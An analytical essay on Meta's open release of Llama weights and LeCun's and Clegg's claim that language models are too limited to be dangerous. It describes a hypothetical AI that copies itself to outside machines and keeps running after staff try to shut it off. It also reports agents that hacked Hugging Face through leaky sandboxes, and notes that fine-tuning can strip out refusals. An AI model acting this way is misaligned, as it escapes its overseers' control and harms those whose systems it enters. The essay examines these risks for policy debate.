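# The claim that language models are not dangerous, as a reason for releasing Llama's weights

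## Llama, open weights and the claim that language models are limited

Llama is Meta's family of language models, first announced in February 2023. In July of that year, Meta began letting the public download the models' weights, the learned numbers that make a model work. Most of its American competitors sold access to their best models but kept the weights private. Critics objected that criminals can download a model as easily as researchers can, and that nobody can recall it afterwards. One reply from Meta's leaders was that models of this kind are too limited to be dangerous. That reply rests on a scientific view of language models that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had worked out in some detail.

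### Language models and their weights

A language model is a program that continues text. Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) explains that the model takes a sequence of words, predicts the next one, and repeats. More precisely, it predicts tokens, which may be words or pieces of words. The model uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token in a fixed vocabulary (32,000 of them in Llama 2), picks one at random in proportion to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and starts again. A chatbot writes everything this way, including recipes and computer programs.

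The probabilities depend on the weights, the numbers by which the program multiplies its input at each step. Training adjusts them automatically over trillions of tokens of text, so that the predictions come closer to the actual next token. The weights are also called parameters, and a model's size is the number of parameters it has. Llama 2 70B has 70 billion. At two bytes each, they take up about 140 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary external drive.

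*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical paper on the third generation of Llama, divides training into two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text, and it gains most of its knowledge this way. It doesn't yet follow instructions or behave like an assistant. In post-training, the developers train it further on examples of good answers and on people's judgements of which answers are better. Meta also adds safety measures at this stage. A Llama model's refusal to help with a fraud therefore comes from its weights, like the rest of its behaviour. For Llama 2 and Llama 3, Meta published both the pre-trained and the post-trained versions.

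### What a person can do with the weights

The user of a closed model sends text to the developer's computers and gets text back. The developer can keep records, filter requests, close an account, or change the model at any time. *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) describes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as generally offering their most advanced models this way. With an open-weight model, the user has the file and can run it without the developer's involvement.

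Open weights give users privacy. Meta's *Introducing Llama 3.1* (2024) advertises that developers can run the models on their own premises, in the cloud or on a laptop without sharing any data with Meta. The company's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* confirms that Meta cannot see what people put into a downloaded model or get out of it. This is useful to a hospital with patient records, but it also prevents Meta from noticing when someone uses a model to write scam letters. Hardware limits use to some extent. Meta halved the precision of its largest Llama 3.1 model so that it would run on a single server, and conceded that the average developer would still find it hard to use. The smaller models run on personal computers and phones.

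The user can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on new examples. This takes far less work than making a model from nothing. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reports that Meta spent about 1.7 million hours of processor time pre-training the largest Llama 2 model, and anyone who downloads it starts with that training already done. Developers have used fine-tuning to make medical assistants. Fine-tuning can also remove a model's refusals, since those are in the weights too. A user can also avoid this work by starting with the pre-trained version, which never went through Meta's safety training.

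Other safeguards are separate from the model, such as Llama Guard, a second model that checks requests and answers for harmful content. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) lists it among the tools that developers can add to their own applications. Users of a closed service cannot switch off such filters because the company runs them, but someone who runs Llama at home can choose not to install them.

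Finally, a downloaded copy of the weights keeps working even if Meta later publishes a better version or a stricter licence. In a letter to Meta's chief executive, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley (2023) contrasted centralised models, which a company can adapt when it discovers abuse, with models like LLaMA, which "will always be available to bad actors" once they are public.

### The releases

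Meta at first offered LLaMA (spelled "Llama" from the second version on) under a noncommercial licence and granted researchers access case by case, which its announcement said was "to maintain integrity and prevent misuse". On March 3, a week after applications opened, someone posted the model on the forum 4chan as a torrent, a file that people share directly between their computers. *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online* (Computing) reported that it then spread through several AI communities. Fortune (2023) noted that anyone could now download LLaMA, tamper with it and put it to any use. Meta said that it would continue its open research despite the leak.

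Llama 2 was the first version Meta intended for the public, for both business and research. Meta trained it in four sizes and released three. Touvron and colleagues explain in a footnote that they delayed the 34-billion-parameter model because they had not had time to "red team" it (deliberately attack it to find where it fails) sufficiently.

| Release | Date | Sizes, in parameters | Who could have the weights |
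|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | February 24, 2023 | 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion | Approved researchers; anyone after the leak of March 3 |
| Llama 2 | July 18, 2023 | 7, 13 and 70 billion | The public, under Meta's licence |
| Llama 3 | April 18, 2024 | 8 and 70 billion | The public, under Meta's licence |
| Llama 3.1 | July 23, 2024 | 8, 70 and 405 billion | The public, under Meta's licence |
| Llama 4 | April 5, 2025 | 109 billion (Scout) and 400 billion (Maverick) | The public, under Meta's licence |

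The table leaves out the interim versions 3.2 and 3.3. The Llama 4 sizes are not quite comparable with the earlier ones, because Scout and Maverick use only 17 billion parameters for any one token, though the computer has to hold all their parameters in memory. Meta also previewed a third Llama 4 model, Behemoth, with nearly two trillion parameters, while it was still in training, but never released it. Lockwood, in *Llama 4*, attributes this to poor performance. Meta's newer models are called Muse.

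Llama's abilities changed a good deal over these two years, so a statement about what it can or cannot do needs a date. In Meta's own tests on MMLU, a commonly used multiple-choice exam that covers dozens of academic and professional subjects, the largest LLaMA scored 63.4%, the largest Llama 2 scored 68.9%, and Llama 3.1 405B scored 87.3%, a little above the 85.1% that Meta recorded for OpenAI's GPT-4. Meta used almost 50 times as much computation to pre-train Llama 3.1 405B as it had for the largest Llama 2.

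### Why "open source" is a disputed name

Meta (2023) called Llama 2 open source when it announced the model, and its leaders have continued to use the term. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source software, objected at once. Its definition forbids licences from discriminating against persons, groups or fields of endeavour. The organisation's *Meta's LLaMa license is not Open Source* said that Meta was confusing open source with "resources available to some users under some conditions".

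Meta's conditions do restrict who can use Llama and for what. Under the *Llama 3.2 Community License*, a company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out must ask Meta for separate permission, and the Llama 4 licence has the same clause. Meta's acceptable use policy prohibits some uses, such as operating an electricity grid or other critical infrastructure. Since Llama 3.2, Meta has also excluded people and companies based in the European Union from its licence for the versions that handle images. A year after its first complaint, the organisation repeated it in *Meta's LLaMa license is still not Open Source* and added the European exclusion to the list. On its FAQ page, Meta answers the question of whether the models are open source by referring to a "bespoke commercial license".

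Critics also object to how little is known about the training data. According to Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report*, Meta has not disclosed which public datasets it used for Llama 4, so outsiders can run and alter the model but cannot rebuild it or examine what went into it. The term "open-weight" avoids the dispute over whether Llama is open source, because it means only that people can download the weights. The dispute matters less for safety than one might expect, because the licence restrains only people who care about breaking a contract, and a fraudster who has downloaded the weights can ignore it.

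### The people

Mark Zuckerberg co-founded Facebook, now Meta, in 2004 and has been its chief executive ever since. Nick Clegg, a former deputy prime minister of the United Kingdom, was Meta's president of global affairs from 2022 until early 2025, and in that role he put the company's case to governments more often than anyone else. Alexandr Wang ran Scale AI, which prepares training data, before joining Meta in June 2025 as chief AI officer. He leads its Superintelligence Labs.

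LeCun, the scientist among them, has been a professor at New York University since 2003 and joined Facebook in 2013 to build up its AI research. According to ITPro's *Who is Yann LeCun?*, he shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for work on neural networks, the technology behind language models. Hinton and Bengio have since warned that AI may endanger humanity, but LeCun thinks such fears are baseless. By January 2026 he had left Meta after 12 years.

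### The limitation thesis

LeCun set out his view at length in March 2024 in an interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*). He said that intelligent behaviour requires an understanding of the physical world, lasting memory, reasoning and planning, and that language models lack these abilities or have them only in a very primitive form. He said the models were useful and could support a whole industry of applications, but would not lead to human-level intelligence.

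LeCun also argues from the way language models predict one word after another. A person explaining a mathematical idea has the idea before explaining it, and the idea is much the same whether the explanation is in French or English. In his account, a language model has no such prior stage and produces each token in turn, much as a distracted person answers an easy question without thinking. Fridman objected that a system working one token at a time might still produce something profound if it had a good enough internal picture of the world. LeCun answered that this assumes the system has such a picture.

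LeCun defines a "world model" as a system that takes the current state of the world and a possible action, and predicts the next state. Such a system can plan by predicting the results of different sequences of actions and choosing one that ends well. LeCun doubts that anyone can build a world model from text, because text carries too little information. In his calculation, a large language model learns from about 10 trillion tokens, or 2 × 10¹³ bytes, which would take a person 170,000 years to read at eight hours a day. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries roughly 20 megabytes a second, so about 10¹⁵ bytes have reached the child's visual cortex, about 50 times as much data as the language model learns from.

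Fridman responded that language is compressed, so a byte of text may hold far more information than a byte of visual data. LeCun acknowledged that philosophers and cognitive scientists disagree about whether intelligence needs grounding in some reality, but he thought it did, even if that reality was simulated. He also pointed out that machines could pass the bar exam, but none could learn to drive in 20 hours, as a 17-year-old can, or clear a dinner table after being shown once.

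LeCun put the thesis more bluntly in an interview with TIME, excerpted in OODA Loop's *Meta's AI Chief Yann LeCun on AGI, Open-Source, and AI Risk*, where he said that language models "can't plan anything other than things they've been trained on". He also likes to say that they understand the world less well than a housecat. Since leaving Meta he has kept this view but made an exception. In *AI for the Real World*, Gamble reports that LeCun believes in language models for coding and mathematics, where reasoning is mostly handling symbols, but still rules them out for everyday planning and common sense.

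LeCun expects machines to reach human-level intelligence one day, through designs other than language models that learn from video and other sensory data. His claim about language models is primarily that there are limits to how intelligent they can become. To conclude from this that they are not dangerous, one must also assume that a system with such limits cannot do great harm.

### Misuse and loss of control

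One kind of danger is misuse, in which a person does harm with a model's help. In their letter, Blumenthal and Hawley gave the example of someone asking for a note that pretends to come from a person's son, who is in trouble and needs money. They reported that ChatGPT declined to write the note and LLaMA wrote it. The swindler supplies the harmful purpose, and the model only needs to write well.

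Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, change or shut down an AI system. This could happen without anyone intending harm. Suppose a company has an AI system run its computer network. To finish its task, the system copies itself to machines outside the company and keeps working after the staff have tried to switch it off.

In the public argument over Llama, the two sides have often discussed different dangers. The senators' letter dealt with spam, fraud, malware, harassment and breaches of privacy. In his best-known remarks, LeCun was answering people who fear that a superhuman machine will escape its makers' control. Fridman introduced him to listeners as someone who believes that human-level AI will come and will neither escape human control nor kill everyone.

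## How Meta's leaders used the claim, 2023 to 2026

### The leak and the senators' letter

On June 6, 2023, three months after LLaMA leaked, Senators Blumenthal and Hawley wrote to Meta asking it to account for the release. They wrote that open access helps researchers find and fix flaws, and that leaving AI to a few companies could entrench firms that already dominate the market. But they objected that Meta should have foreseen the leak and seemed to have made no meaningful assessment of the risks. They regarded LLaMA as a significant advance on the models previously available to the public. People were already using it to write profiles and automate conversations on Tinder, and Stanford researchers had taken down Alpaca, a chatbot built from LLaMA, after it gave false and troubling answers.

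The senators asked Zuckerberg nine questions, including whether Meta had considered letting researchers use the model through a service of its own, and whether it had guidelines for keeping a model from the public, for example when the model is "highly capable of performing particular tasks". They were treating capability as a possible reason to withhold a model. In June 2023 Zuckerberg declined to comment on the letter but, as VentureBeat reported, reaffirmed Meta's commitment to an "open science-based approach to AI". This appeal to the value of shared research would apply equally to weak and strong models. He addressed whether capability is a reason to withhold a model on a podcast the following April.

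### Clegg on the radio

By then Meta was deciding whether to release Llama 2 openly. In an interview three years later, reported in French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*, LeCun said the leadership debated the question every week. He and Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, argued hard for release, and in the end Zuckerberg said, "Yeah, we're going to open source Llama 2. Tell me how."

Meta announced the release on July 18, 2023, and Clegg defended it the next morning on BBC Radio 4's news programme *Today*. He said that warnings of existential danger were mostly about superintelligent models that could think for themselves and reproduce, that no such models existed, and that Meta's fell far short of that. Taylor (2023), in *Meta top exec Nick Clegg says A.I. large language models are actually*, quotes him as saying, "In fact, in many ways, they're quite stupid." He called them "vast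 textual databases" that work like a gigantic auto-fill tool and have "no innate autonomous intelligence at all". The auto-fill comparison fairly describes next-word prediction, but "databases" is misleading, because a model's weights don't store documents that people can look up.

Clegg was citing the limits of language models as a reason to accept a release made the day before. This was a reply to people who fear loss of control, but not to Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who co-chaired the British government's AI review. Hall had said that nobody could regulate Meta's model and that releasing it was like "giving people a template to build a nuclear bomb". Such a template would be dangerous because of what a person could do with it, even though it has no intelligence.

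According to The Independent's *Talk of AI dangers has ‘run ahead of the technology’*, Clegg called Hall's comparison "complete hyperbole", and it did greatly exaggerate what Llama 2 could do. He also replied that companies were releasing models openly all the time, so Meta was not doing anything new. This is an argument about marginal risk, and it works only if the models already available were about as capable as the new one. The senators had said this was not true of the original LLaMA. Clegg added that 350 people had stress-tested Meta's models over several months, and that he was confident Llama 2 was safer than other open models. This argument is about safeguards, which users of an open-weight model can remove.

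LeCun spoke more openly about misuse in a Fast Company profile after the release, *Why Meta’s Yann LeCun isn’t buying the AI doomer narrative*. He acknowledged that people might abuse a free model, but thought that wider access would improve the technology faster. He compared existing language models to "a car that rides three miles an hour and crashes often", and a better model to a faster car, which is scarier but has brakes, seatbelts and airbags. The comparison fits open weights a little awkwardly, because people who have the weights can remove a model's safeguards. LeCun's main reason for openness in the interview was political. He expected people to do almost everything online through an AI assistant, and he did not want a small group of Silicon Valley engineers to control it.

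### The Senate hearing

On September 19, 2023, LeCun testified before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence. In his written statement, *Testimony of Yann LeCun* (2023), he told the senators that language models "have limited abilities to reason" and that even the most powerful AI systems were far from human intelligence. He made these points in a section on the current state of the technology. He argued for open source in the next section, but did not cite these limits as a reason. He argued instead that outsiders can test open models and find their weaknesses, that small businesses get tools they could not build themselves, and that American companies set the standard that others build on. He added that this did not mean "every model can or should be open sourced".

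Mark Warner, the chairman of the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, opened the hearing by warning that companies that publish the weights of powerful models help foreign governments as well as startups and researchers (*Open Hearing*, 2024). He asked LeCun how Meta could give everyone access and still have guardrails. LeCun replied that the models released so far were basic infrastructure. "In themselves, those systems are not particularly useful," he said, because somebody has to adapt them to a particular job first. This reply also played down the released models, but it offers little reassurance, since the people who adapt them may include the foreign governments Warner had in mind.

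Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University who testified beside LeCun, agreed that open source suits basic infrastructure. He was less convinced that it was the best way to reduce harm from specific powerful models. He preferred those to be closed, like OpenAI's ChatGPT, which OpenAI did not allow developers in China to use at the time.

Senator Martin Heinrich asked whether the safety team at Meta, or at any AI developer, could know enough to judge whether opening a model was wise. LeCun recalled the restricted release of LLaMA and described a longer process for Llama 2. He said Meta had removed the most toxic material from the training data, assigned a separate group to spend thousands of hours trying to make the model misbehave, let hackers at the DefCon conference try to break it, and offered rewards to people who reported flaws. He added that open language models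 had been around for three years and that "the harm has not materialized so far". In this answer, he did not mention that LLaMA had leaked beyond the vetted researchers within about a week.

Experience with open models is a better argument for release than the claim that language models are too stupid to be dangerous, because it rests on what people have done with the models and not on a theory of intelligence. But that experience covers only models like the ones people have had for a while, and each new Llama was meant to be better than the last.

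Senator Jon Ossoff said that he wasn't sure what LeCun was proposing. LeCun answered that the law should neither require open source nor regulate it "out of existence". He disagreed with people who thought that AI would become too dangerous to share, saying that "the way to make the technology safe is to actually make it open". He imagined that in perhaps a decade or two, everyone would have a staff of artificial assistants that might be smarter than the people they worked for. He wanted those systems to be open too, so his argument cannot rest on the stupidity of language models in 2023.

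Towards the end Warner asked whether the public should trust companies alone to test their models. LeCun said this was why regulation existed for products such as driving aids and medical software. He then warned against extrapolating from the limits of current systems, and described those limits. He said language models were good at poems but bad at facts, and were unsuitable for defence because they could not plan. They could only retrieve plans from their training and adapt them to the situation, which he considered closer to memory than to planning.

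Benjamin Jensen, who teaches at the Marine Corps University, called this the panel's first major disagreement. He said that much of good military planning consists of retrieving knowledge and talking a problem through until it is well defined, and that language models could already help with that. He did not dispute LeCun's description of the models, but he thought it mattered less because a human planner would be there to do the rest. The same disagreement arises in the argument about misuse, where the human planner may be a criminal.

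### The argument against early regulation

In the autumn of 2023 governments began to discuss rules for advanced AI, and the British government invited leaders and companies to a summit at Bletchley Park in early November. The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief says OpenAI's and Google Deepmind's AI optimism is overblown* summarises what LeCun told the *Financial Times* before the summit. He said that today's models did not understand the world, plan or truly reason, and called the idea that they could lead to the end of humanity "preposterous". He argued that regulating research would help the largest companies shut out competitors, and that it was "incredibly arrogant" of those companies to suggest that only they could develop AI safely. He also told the newspaper that the debate about existential risk was premature until someone had a design for a system that could learn as well as a cat.

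LeCun used the models' limits here as a reason to wait, and the danger of monopoly as a reason not to regulate research at all. He relied more on the danger of monopoly when he argued with other scientists on X. In a post discussed in The Decoder's *Meta-AI chief Yann LeCun fears bleak AI future*, he accused Hinton and Bengio, among others, of giving ammunition to companies that were lobbying for a ban on open AI research. If the companies succeeded, he wrote, the result would be a catastrophe in which "a small number of companies will control AI". The forum thread *Regulate Us!* reproduces his wording.

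Clegg made the case to the press in London on the eve of the summit, warning against regulating too soon (Hogg, 2023, *Meta exec and former U.K. Deputy Prime Minister compares AI fears*). He compared the fear of AI to the "moral panic" about video games in the 1980s and to earlier panics about radio and the bicycle. He said that critics were trying to outdo each other with outlandish theories. As an example, he said that people had predicted ten years earlier that self-driving vehicles would by now have put every truck driver out of work, yet America was short of truck drivers. The example shows that people can overestimate AI, but it concerns self-driving vehicles and has little bearing on what someone can do with a downloaded language model.

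President Biden signed an executive order on October 30 that required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the US government. A few days later, LeCun, the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and several company founders signed an open letter to Biden. They objected that the order defined the models it covered too broadly and would put burdens on small open-source developers that only large companies could bear. They also defended open source as a way to keep software safe and prevent monopoly. These arguments do not depend on language models being weak, and neither does one LeCun gave WIRED in December, that AI systems would one day hold most human knowledge and only open ones could reflect the whole of human culture.

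### "Really not that smart"

LeCun tied the limits of language models to their release most directly in an interview with TIME on January 26, 2024. The interviewer, Billy Perrigo, later wrote that Meta had committed to open source under LeCun's "spiritual leadership". Perrigo asked LeCun how he could be sure that open models would not give powerful tools to people who would misuse them, particularly if attack turned out to be easier than defence. LeCun cited a new report by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, on whether current systems make it easier to come up with recipes for biological weapons. He said the report found that they don't, and explained that "current systems are really not that smart". He said they learn from public data and cannot invent anything, so they can only repeat more or less what a person could find with Google.

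This is a claim about uplift, and it gives two reasons, that the models are not intelligent and that what they know is already public. The second is more relevant. A search engine has no intelligence in LeCun's sense and still saves people a great deal of work, so a lack of intelligence does not by itself show that a tool is useless to an attacker. The important question is how much a model helps beyond what a search engine provides, which experiments can test by giving people a task.

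LeCun then limited the claim to current systems. He said that "future systems are a different story", because they might be extremely capable and society would have to weigh the risks against the benefits. He thought the best strategy would still be to share the technology widely, so that progress was as fast as possible and malicious users stayed behind. In his words, "it's my good AI against your bad AI". Earlier in the interview, Perrigo had asked whether Meta's approach would remain appropriate as its models approached human-level intelligence, and LeCun had replied that "the first-order answer is yes".

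So LeCun would release weak models because they give attackers no help, and strong ones because openness helps defenders more. His policy therefore never depended on current models being weak, though their weakness made it easier to accept in 2024. Perrigo challenged his argument about strong models, observing that police and armies have a monopoly on force and that nobody would have one in a world of open AI. LeCun replied that Americans can buy guns anywhere. Perrigo asked whether that was going well, and LeCun said that guns were a much bigger danger to Americans than AI.

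LeCun also said in this interview that researchers would have to reach "cat-level intelligence" before human-level intelligence, and were still very far from it. Perrigo objected that cats cannot draw on humanity's recorded knowledge. LeCun replied that most human knowledge is not in text, because people acquire it as infants by watching the world. He may be right, but that does little to show that a release is safe, because a person who wants to write malware or a convincing fraud needs the part of human knowledge that is in text.

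The comparison became one of LeCun's standard replies to warnings about AI. In May 2024 Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's work on controlling very advanced AI, resigned and said that the world urgently needed to work out how to control systems much smarter than people. LeCun responded on X that people would first need some hint of a design for a system smarter than a house cat. The comparison is at least relevant to Leike's fear, which was about loss of control, but in the press it tended to be taken to mean that language models were harmless in general.

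On the Lex Fridman Podcast that March, LeCun had explained why he thought so little of language models. *Highlights from Lex Fridman’s interview of Yann LeCun* quotes one of his arguments, that every token a model produces carries some chance of taking the answer outside the set of reasonable ones. If that chance is *e* for each token, and the errors are independent, an answer of *n* tokens stays reasonable with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. With an error rate of 1%, an answer of 100 tokens would stay reasonable about 37% of the time, and one of 500 tokens less than 1% of the time. LeCun acknowledged that independence was "a very strong assumption". The calculation also doesn't account for users discarding bad answers and asking again, so a swindler could still get the one good letter they need.

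LeCun also said that nobody knew how to train an AI system to divide a plan into the right levels for itself. His example was a trip from his office in New York to Paris. The traveller divides it into getting to the airport and catching a plane, then divides getting to the airport into going down to the street and hailing a taxi, and so on down to standing up from the chair. At the start of the programme, he had made a different argument about the dangers of AI, saying that people are "fundamentally good" and that many of those who expect disaster do not believe people are good. That premise is about the people who will have the weights and does not depend on how clever the models are.

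### Zuckerberg's condition

Zuckerberg took a different position in a podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel that came out on April 18, 2024, the day Meta released Llama 3. He said that he was strongly inclined towards open source but had not promised to release everything. Meta would not release its models, he said, if there were a qualitative change in what they could do and it felt that releasing them would be irresponsible. Nolan (2025) later described this as leaving himself "some wiggle room".

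LeCun had also told the Senate that some models should stay closed, but he had not named an ability that would justify keeping a model closed. Zuckerberg made release depend on a model's abilities, and he expected Llama's to grow. He told Patel that Meta had begun with fairly modest ideas about chatbots and had come to realise that "we've got to solve general intelligence". Training the models on code had unexpectedly made them better at reasoning about other things. Llama 2 had needed specially written code to use tools such as a search engine. Llama 3 could do much of this by itself, and Meta wanted to build more independent behaviour into Llama 4. He predicted that users would soon give an assistant a complicated task and leave it to work on its own.

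A month earlier LeCun had told Fridman that language models "certainly can't plan". LeCun, the company's chief scientist, and Zuckerberg, its chief executive, were defending the same releases but expected Llama to develop differently. LeCun's view implied that a language model would never bring about the change Zuckerberg had in mind, and that the condition would apply only to some later kind of AI. Zuckerberg expected Llama's weakness to be temporary, so any reason it gave for releasing the weights would eventually stop applying.

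Zuckerberg also did not say which abilities would meet the condition or how Meta would measure them, and Meta would be the judge. He told Patel that he did not believe in a single threshold of intelligence and expected progress to be gradual. Gradual progress makes a qualitative change hard to recognise, because each model may look like a small step from the one before. He sounded even more cautious in a public letter on superintelligence in July 2025.

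### California's SB 1047

The dispute over release reached the California legislature in 2024, when state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047. The bill covered models that took more than $100 million and more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. Their developers would have had to write safety plans and take care to prevent catastrophic harm, such as an attack with a biological weapon or a cyberattack that did at least $500 million of damage. The state's attorney general could have sued developers who failed to do so. Hinton and Bengio supported the bill, and Meta opposed it.

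LeCun was among the bill's best-known critics. He argued that lawmakers should regulate the uses of AI rather than the basic technology. He said that if developers were liable for what other people did with their models, they would stop releasing them openly, which would hurt the companies and researchers who depended on open models. He also saw fear of existential risk behind the bill, and he dismissed that risk as an illusion. The limitation thesis supports only this last point. The liability argument is, if anything, stronger for a more capable model, because its developer has more to fear from what people might do with it.

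The claim that current models are weak also had little bearing on the bill, which was written for stronger ones. Meta pre-trained Llama 3.1 405B, the largest model it had released, with about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, well under half the bill's threshold. The two sides disagreed about how to prepare for the models that would come next. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024, without claiming that language models were harmless. One of his objections was that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous.

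### LeCun's last year at Meta and the printing press

In July 2025 Nicholas Thompson, the chief executive of *The Atlantic*, asked LeCun whether his optimism about AI came in part from his belief that language models, as currently designed, would never become all-powerful. LeCun called this "a correct assessment", according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* (2025). He also said that other kinds of AI would match or surpass people in almost every domain, possibly within a decade, though he could not imagine even being on a good path to human-level intelligence in less than five years. He wanted to give those systems objectives and guardrails that would make them as safe as airliners, but acknowledged that this was "not a solved problem".

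By LeCun's own estimate, then, the limits of AI might reassure people for only a few more years. On this occasion, he gave other reasons for open release. He said that open systems are safer because more people examine them, that open research moves faster, and that the biggest danger was a future in which a few companies controlled the assistants through which everyone gets information. When Thompson asked about DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, using Llama, LeCun answered that 12 of the 13 people who built the first Llama had been in Paris, and that good ideas can come from anywhere.

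LeCun announced in November 2025 that he was leaving Meta to start AMI Labs, a company that builds AI around world models. He explained why at VivaTech, a technology fair in Paris, in 2026. Zuckerberg had supported his research on world models, according to French Tech Journal, but in 2025 Zuckerberg set up a new laboratory to link Meta's research group with the Llama organisation, and the researchers got drawn into its short-term goals. There was also talk of restricting what they could publish. LeCun said he was still on good terms with Zuckerberg and Bosworth.

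In an interview with the journalist Steven Levy at VivaTech, LeCun accused Anthropic and similar companies of "basically lobbying to essentially make open source illegal". He compared them to the Catholic Church and the Ottoman Empire, which tried to resist the printing press. The press went on to bring mass literacy, the Enlightenment and the end of feudalism. He said language models are the same kind of technology, because they spread knowledge and do not generate it. He called anyone who wanted to block them as dangerous "a medieval obscurantist".

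This version of the argument for release also assumes that language models are limited. If a model only passes on what people already know, restricting it looks like censorship. But a printing press copies a text that somebody has already written, whereas a language model writes a new one on request, and can then answer questions about it and correct its mistakes. LeCun himself said at the same event that language models were superhuman at translation and at some kinds of coding. A program that a model writes for someone to run is hard to describe as knowledge in circulation.

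He dismissed predictions of a security disaster by citing another precedent. Email had brought spam and scams, and "we fixed those too", in French Tech Journal's paraphrase. The comparison has some merit. A spam filter works for the recipient whatever software the sender used, which suggests that society can adapt to some kinds of misuse without controlling the models. But the fixes for email took years, and people lost a good deal of money to scams in the meantime.

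By the time LeCun made these remarks, Meta had become much less open, and Chinese laboratories were producing the leading open models. Levy said that people no longer looked to Meta to carry the torch. LeCun replied, "Carrying the PyTorch," referring to the free software for building neural networks that came out of his old laboratory.

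## The argument set out step by step

Clegg and LeCun gave their reasons piecemeal, in interviews and hearings, and neither wrote out the whole argument for release. Put together from their remarks, it has six steps:

1. Language models lack certain abilities, such as understanding the physical world, lasting memory, reasoning and planning.
2. A system without these abilities cannot escape human control.
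3. Nor can it give people much help in doing grave harm.
4. So it is safe to release a language model's weights.
5. Release brings benefits, such as faster research, more competition and a wider choice of AI assistants.
6. So Meta should release the weights.

In slides for a talk at Harvard, LeCun (2024) listed most of the abilities in the first step as missing from AI. Clegg relied on the first two steps in his radio interview because he was answering people who feared that AI would run out of control. LeCun added the claim about misuse when TIME asked him about people with bad intentions.

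The word "grave" in the argument excludes the fraud, spam and harassment that the senators wrote about, so "safe" can only mean that release won't lead to a catastrophe. Meta would still have to weigh these smaller harms against the benefits before concluding that it should release anything.

### Escaping human control

The inference that humans can control a system that can't plan or remember is fairly convincing. To keep running against its operators' wishes, a system would have to foresee what they will do, plan several steps ahead and remember what it has already tried. If language models can't plan or remember, they can't do this, and Clegg's reassurance was reasonable.

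LeCun also has a reason for expecting even capable AI to stay under control. He told TIME that it is a fallacy to think an intelligent system will want to take over. Humans have a drive to dominate because they evolved as a social species, he said, whereas orangutans live alone and have no use for one. He argued that people will set the goals of AI systems and would be stupid to include domination among them. The orangutan comparison is about systems that want power for its own sake, so it doesn't cover a system that copies itself to another company's machines to help it finish the task its owner gave it.

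In July 2026 OpenAI's agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks on their own, hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for download. LeCun discussed this and similar incidents with Forlini (2026) in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. He said that the agents had done exactly what people asked of them, and that the sandboxes, closed-off environments meant to keep them away from other machines, "were leaky and horribly designed". He called such incidents totally preventable.

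LeCun may well be right that a better sandbox would have stopped the agents. But his 2026 defence, that careful operators can contain the models, is different from Clegg's in 2023, that the models had no autonomous intelligence. Only OpenAI has to build a good sandbox for an agent it runs, whereas everyone who downloads the weights of a model that can do the same things has to build one. LeCun himself told Forlini that even many AI laboratories lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity.

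### Helping people do harm

The claim that language models give people little help in doing grave harm doesn't follow from their inability to plan, or from their staying under control. A colour photocopier understands nothing, cannot plan and stays under control, but it is a great help to a forger. Planning and control concern what a machine does by itself, and in misuse a person brings the planning, the memory and the bad intentions. Jensen made much the same point about military planners at the Senate hearing. The claim about misuse therefore needs its own defence, and LeCun has offered several.

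One is the comparison he drew with a search engine when speaking to TIME. If a language model only repeats text that anyone can find with Google, it helps a criminal little more than a web browser does.

This is the right kind of argument, because it compares the model with what the criminal would otherwise use. Its weak point is the assumption that public information is easy to find and use. The parts of a procedure may be scattered across twenty specialist papers, and a newcomer may not know which words to search for. A language model can explain a paper in plain language, pick out the step that matters and answer questions about it. LeCun himself told TIME that people would stop using search engines and ask their assistants instead. By 2026 he thought this had largely happened. *On the importance of Open Source AI* (Belshaw, 2026) transcribes his keynote at the UN's Open Source Week, in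 which he said that people with a question now ask an assistant instead of going to a primary source. They would have little reason to switch if the assistant were no better than a search engine.

The claim about misuse is also in some tension with the claim about benefits, since models are supposed to greatly help students, doctors and small companies but barely help criminals. A defender of release can fairly answer that most of the benefit comes from saving many people a little time on ordinary work, while grave harm usually requires rare skills and materials that saved time can't supply. The same model could be very useful to a million office workers and useless to somebody trying to grow a dangerous virus. But this answer relies on the difficulty of causing grave harm, so it would work just as well for a clever model as for a stupid one.

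LeCun made a related point on the Lex Fridman Podcast, where he said that having a list of instructions for a weapon is a long way from being able to build it. Someone with a perfect recipe for a biological weapon still needs the ingredients, the equipment and the skill that comes from years in a laboratory. The argument is strong for weapons of this kind, but it fails where the model's output is the finished product. If a model writes a working malicious program, or a letter that tricks someone out of their savings, the user has nothing left to build. Even in the laboratory, a person can tell the model what went wrong and ask what to try next, and only experiments can show how much that helps.

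LeCun gave a further reason at a meeting in Seoul in October 2026. He said that developers can fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers, according to the Korean news report *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026). This is some reassurance about a model that a company runs for its customers, but it is hardly a reason to release weights, because anyone who downloads them can fine-tune the model to give dangerous answers.

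### Later models

If all of LeCun's claims were true of Llama 2, they would be a reason to release Llama 2. To justify a policy of releasing each new Llama, they must also hold for models not yet built. LeCun thinks they do, because he believes language models' limitations come from their design. On the Big Technology Podcast in March 2025, he said that developers had nearly run out of natural text, that further training was bringing diminishing returns, and that there was "absolutely no way" to reach human-level AI just by making language models bigger.

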